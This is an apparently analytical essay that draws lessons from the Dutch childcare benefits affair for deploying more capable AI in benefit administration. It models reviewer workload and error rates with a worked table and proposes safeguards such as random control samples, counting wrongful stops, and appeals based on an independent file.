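Other teams used the model's risk scores in fraud investigations and address inspections. This kind of reuse could do more harm if a more capable model produced text instead of scores. A score of 0.8 looks like an estimate, but a sentence such as "the mother could not explain the cash payments" looks like an established fact. An investigator who reads it in a summary may not realise that a model wrote it, or that nobody asked the mother about the payments.

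Dienst Toeslagen wants to use algorithms to help claimants, for example by alerting parents when a child turns four and will probably start school. In its policy, the office postpones deciding whether staff may use information from such contacts to select people for enforcement. Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that she now works fewer hours. The office could use this to correct her benefit before a debt builds up, or to investigate earlier years. Parents who fear an investigation will tell the chatbot less.

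Staff used to pass on risk scores without recording that they had done so. Newer systems could at least log who opened a summary and for what purpose, but the logs would not track reuse if staff copied the text into an email.

### Counting savings

The Benefits office had to save €25 million a year through extra checks, and managers used that amount as a target. More capable AI would not remove the pressure to meet it. If the office trained or chose a system based on how much money it saved, a more capable system could pursue those savings more efficiently.

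Such a target can count a mistake as a success. If the office stops 2,500 benefits worth €10,000 a year each, it saves €25 million. If 500 of those families were entitled to the money, €5 million of the saving is money the office owes them. Unless those families object, the accounts will still show that the office met its target. A system that stopped only the other 2,000 benefits would be better, but it would fall €5 million short of the target.

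### The same file at every stage

Objection officials and judges relied on files the Benefits office had compiled. AI could make them depend even more on a single source. If the caseworker, the objection official and the judge all read the same AI summary, all three will miss whatever it leaves out. In the CAF 11 group investigation, the file lacked the public inspection reports on the childminding agency, so even an accurate summary would have been as misleading as the file itself.

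A complete file does not fully solve this either, because if the objection official and the caseworker use the same model, the model may misread the same bank statement twice. But a model could also search thousands of pages for a receipt that a hurried official overlooked, which would have helped parents whose papers the office had received but filed badly.

Access to files is still a problem. In its 2025–2026 session, parliament debated the disadvantage to parents when the tax authority does not provide their files (Tweede Kamer, *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*). Dienst Toeslagen's information plan puts more emphasis on delivering compensation files quickly and simply, and less on checking each file extensively. That is understandable when so many parents are waiting, but it makes missing documents more likely to go unnoticed.

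### How many mistakes reviewers can catch

Public bodies usually promise that a person will review what AI produces. How well that review works depends on the workload, as an invented example shows. A model drafts 20,000 decisions a month, each for a different family, and wrongly lowers or stops the benefit in 3% of them. Reviewers have 4,000 hours a month, enough to spend 12 minutes on each draft, and they catch half of the errors in the drafts they read. The office sends out any draft that nobody has time to review.

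The number of families wrongly affected is *N* × *e* × (1 − *r* × *c*), where *N* is the number of drafts, *e* is the error rate, *r* is the share of drafts that reviewers read, and *c* is the share of errors they catch in the drafts they read. Each row after the first changes one figure.

| Situation | Drafts reviewed | Wrong drafts | Errors caught | Families wrongly affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
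| Starting point | 20,000 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| 40,000 drafts a month | 20,000 | 1,200 | 300 | 900 |
| Error rate of 1.5% | 20,000 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 24 minutes per review | 10,000 | 600 | 150 | 450 |
| Reviewers catch 25% | 20,000 | 600 | 150 | 450 |
| Reviewers catch 80% | 20,000 | 600 | 480 | 120 |

Doubling the number of drafts triples the number of families harmed, because nobody reads the extra 20,000. More time per review does not help unless the office also hires staff. At 24 minutes per draft, reviewers get through only half of them. Even if they caught every error in that half, errors in the other half would still harm 300 families, as many as at the start.

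A better model can prevent more harm than a mediocre review. If the model's error rate were 1.5%, the office could abolish the review and still harm no more families than before. But if the office used this model to draft 40,000 decisions with the same reviewers, it would harm 450 families a month, more than it did with the worse model.

The office could easily miss all this. If it estimated the error rate from the drafts that reviewers changed, it would find 300 errors in 20,000 drafts, or 1.5%, when the true rate was 3%. Less attentive reviewers would make the system look more accurate. If they caught only a quarter of the errors, the estimate would fall to 0.75%.

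The real office cannot feasibly review everything. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën expects it to pay about €22 billion to more than 6 million households in 2026. It processes over 50 million applications, changes, payments, letters and decisions a year, more than 90% of them without human involvement. At 12 minutes each, reviewing them all would take ten million hours, or the work of about 7,000 full-time staff.

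Reviewers can do more if they concentrate on drafts that would hurt someone. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 drafts lower or stop a benefit. Reviewers could then spend an hour on each. If that let them catch 80% of the errors, 120 families would be wrongly affected instead of 300. But nobody would look at drafts that wrongly left a benefit too low, so the office would need another way to find those.

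### Limits of the comparison

A sceptic could object that we can learn little about modern AI from an old scorecard used in a harsh legal system. The scorecard could not read a letter or explain its scores, and it selected only a minority of the recognised victims. The courts have dropped the rule that caused most of the harm. The government plans to replace childcare benefit in 2029 with direct payments to childcare organisations.

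This is a good argument against using the affair to predict how accurate or biased a modern system will be. It is a weaker argument against the lessons about savings targets, incomplete files and officials without authority, because those failures did not depend on the scorecard. The Benefits office also expects to run the existing benefit schemes for at least another ten years.

Institutions seem to react in similar ways to complaints about different systems. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems, including chatbots and grading algorithms. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted challenges, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made tactical concessions. The Dutch authorities did several of these things when they withheld documents from the courts and gave parliament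 incomplete answers. But the paper covers well-documented disputes, so it cannot show how common such behaviour is among all users of AI.

### AI that checks the office

The best argument for more capable AI is that it could look for the office's own mistakes. Caseworkers often stopped a benefit without sending the required reminder. Software that checked the files every night could have warned them before they stopped a benefit.

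A program that compares dates could have done this in 2014, without a language model. The office had not decided to look for such mistakes, and that mattered more than any lack of technology. A language model could do more, because it can read bank statements, handwritten notes and letters in other languages. In the CAF 11 file, for example, a counter employee noted that a couple had brought in what seemed to be the right papers. A language model might have flagged that note and the fact that the couple's benefit was still stopped.

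False alarms would also do less harm here than in fraud detection, because a false alarm about a missing reminder leads only to an unnecessary letter, while one about fraud may leave a family without its income. The office already proposes in its policy to analyse questions, complaints and objections for patterns. Its ban on complex self-learning systems would not prevent such checks, as long as they only prompted staff to look again.

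Before October 2019, however, even an excellent checker that followed the office's reading of the law would have approved a demand for €8,313 from a parent over a shortfall of €296.20. It could have found skipped reminders and overlooked receipts, but only a different rule would have helped that parent.

### Safeguards for the documented failures

#### No effect before review

New applicants could wait months for their first payment because the risk model had selected them, and the stop-reminder letter ended payments before parents could respond. The office should therefore pay both existing recipients and new applicants until a person has reviewed their case. An AI agent that sends letters should have no technical means of stopping a payment.

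Paying applicants during a review costs money. Suppose 1,000 new applicants each claim €700 a month, a review takes two months, and 39% turn out not to be entitled to the benefit, the same as the share of childcare reviews in which caseworkers stopped it. The office would pay €546,000 to people who were not entitled to it. If it withheld payment instead, it would leave 610 entitled families short of €854,000 in total. A firm deadline for the review would limit the cost. The office could also bear any overpayment made after that deadline, so that parents don't build up debts because the office is slow.

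#### Random control samples

The risk model's examples came largely from suspicious claims, and the office did not check whether the verdicts were right. In the invented example, staff could judge 400 randomly chosen cases a month without seeing the model's draft. At an hour each, this would take a tenth of the review time. They would find about 12 errors, which would put the true error rate roughly between 1.5% and 5%. After a year, the range would narrow to about 2.5% to 3.5%. The sample would include drafts that left a benefit too low.

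The office would have to measure the error rate again whenever it changed models, because a rate measured with one model is little guide to another's. Such a change can happen quickly, as the parliamentary questions in *Vragen van de leden El Boujdaini en Neijenhuis* (2026) show with UWV's switch from the French chatbot Le Chat to a pilot with Microsoft's Copilot.

#### Counting wrongful stops

Managers at the Benefits office had a savings target, but the government did not report how many fraud labels were unjustified until years later. An office should publish an estimate of how many payments it wrongly stopped beside the money it saved, and subtract what it owes the families from those savings. It should base the estimate on the random sample as well as on successful objections, because most parents never objected.

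#### Authority to depart from the rule

A caseworker who found a €200 shortfall could not limit the demand to €200. Reviewers need the legal power to reduce a demand in this way, and managers who expect them to use it. They also need enough time, because changing a draft decision takes more work than approving it. Discretion can favour some groups over others, so a second official should check a sample of these decisions, including cases where the reviewer followed the rule. If reviewers keep making the same exception, the ministry should change the rule so that families don't have to depend on a sympathetic official.

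#### Appeal on an independent file

Parents and judges should receive the original documents, the dates of every letter, the model's draft and the reviewer's changes. An AI summary can be added but should not replace any of these. Someone outside the department that made the decision should compile the file and, before the hearing, ask the parent what is missing. A court that uses AI to search the file should choose the system itself.

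Pi and colleagues advise people who challenge AI to rely on their procedural rights as well as on technical arguments. That worked for the CAF 11 parent who won in court in March 2017. With a complete file, a parent could show that the office never sent a reminder, without understanding how a language model works.

Pi and colleagues also warn that a successful challenge may change little unless people keep up the pressure afterwards. The CAF 11 parents were still waiting for an offer a year after the Ombudsman recommended compensation. A court that finds a mistake should therefore be able to order the office to search other files for the same mistake and report back by a fixed date. Capable AI would make that search much easier.
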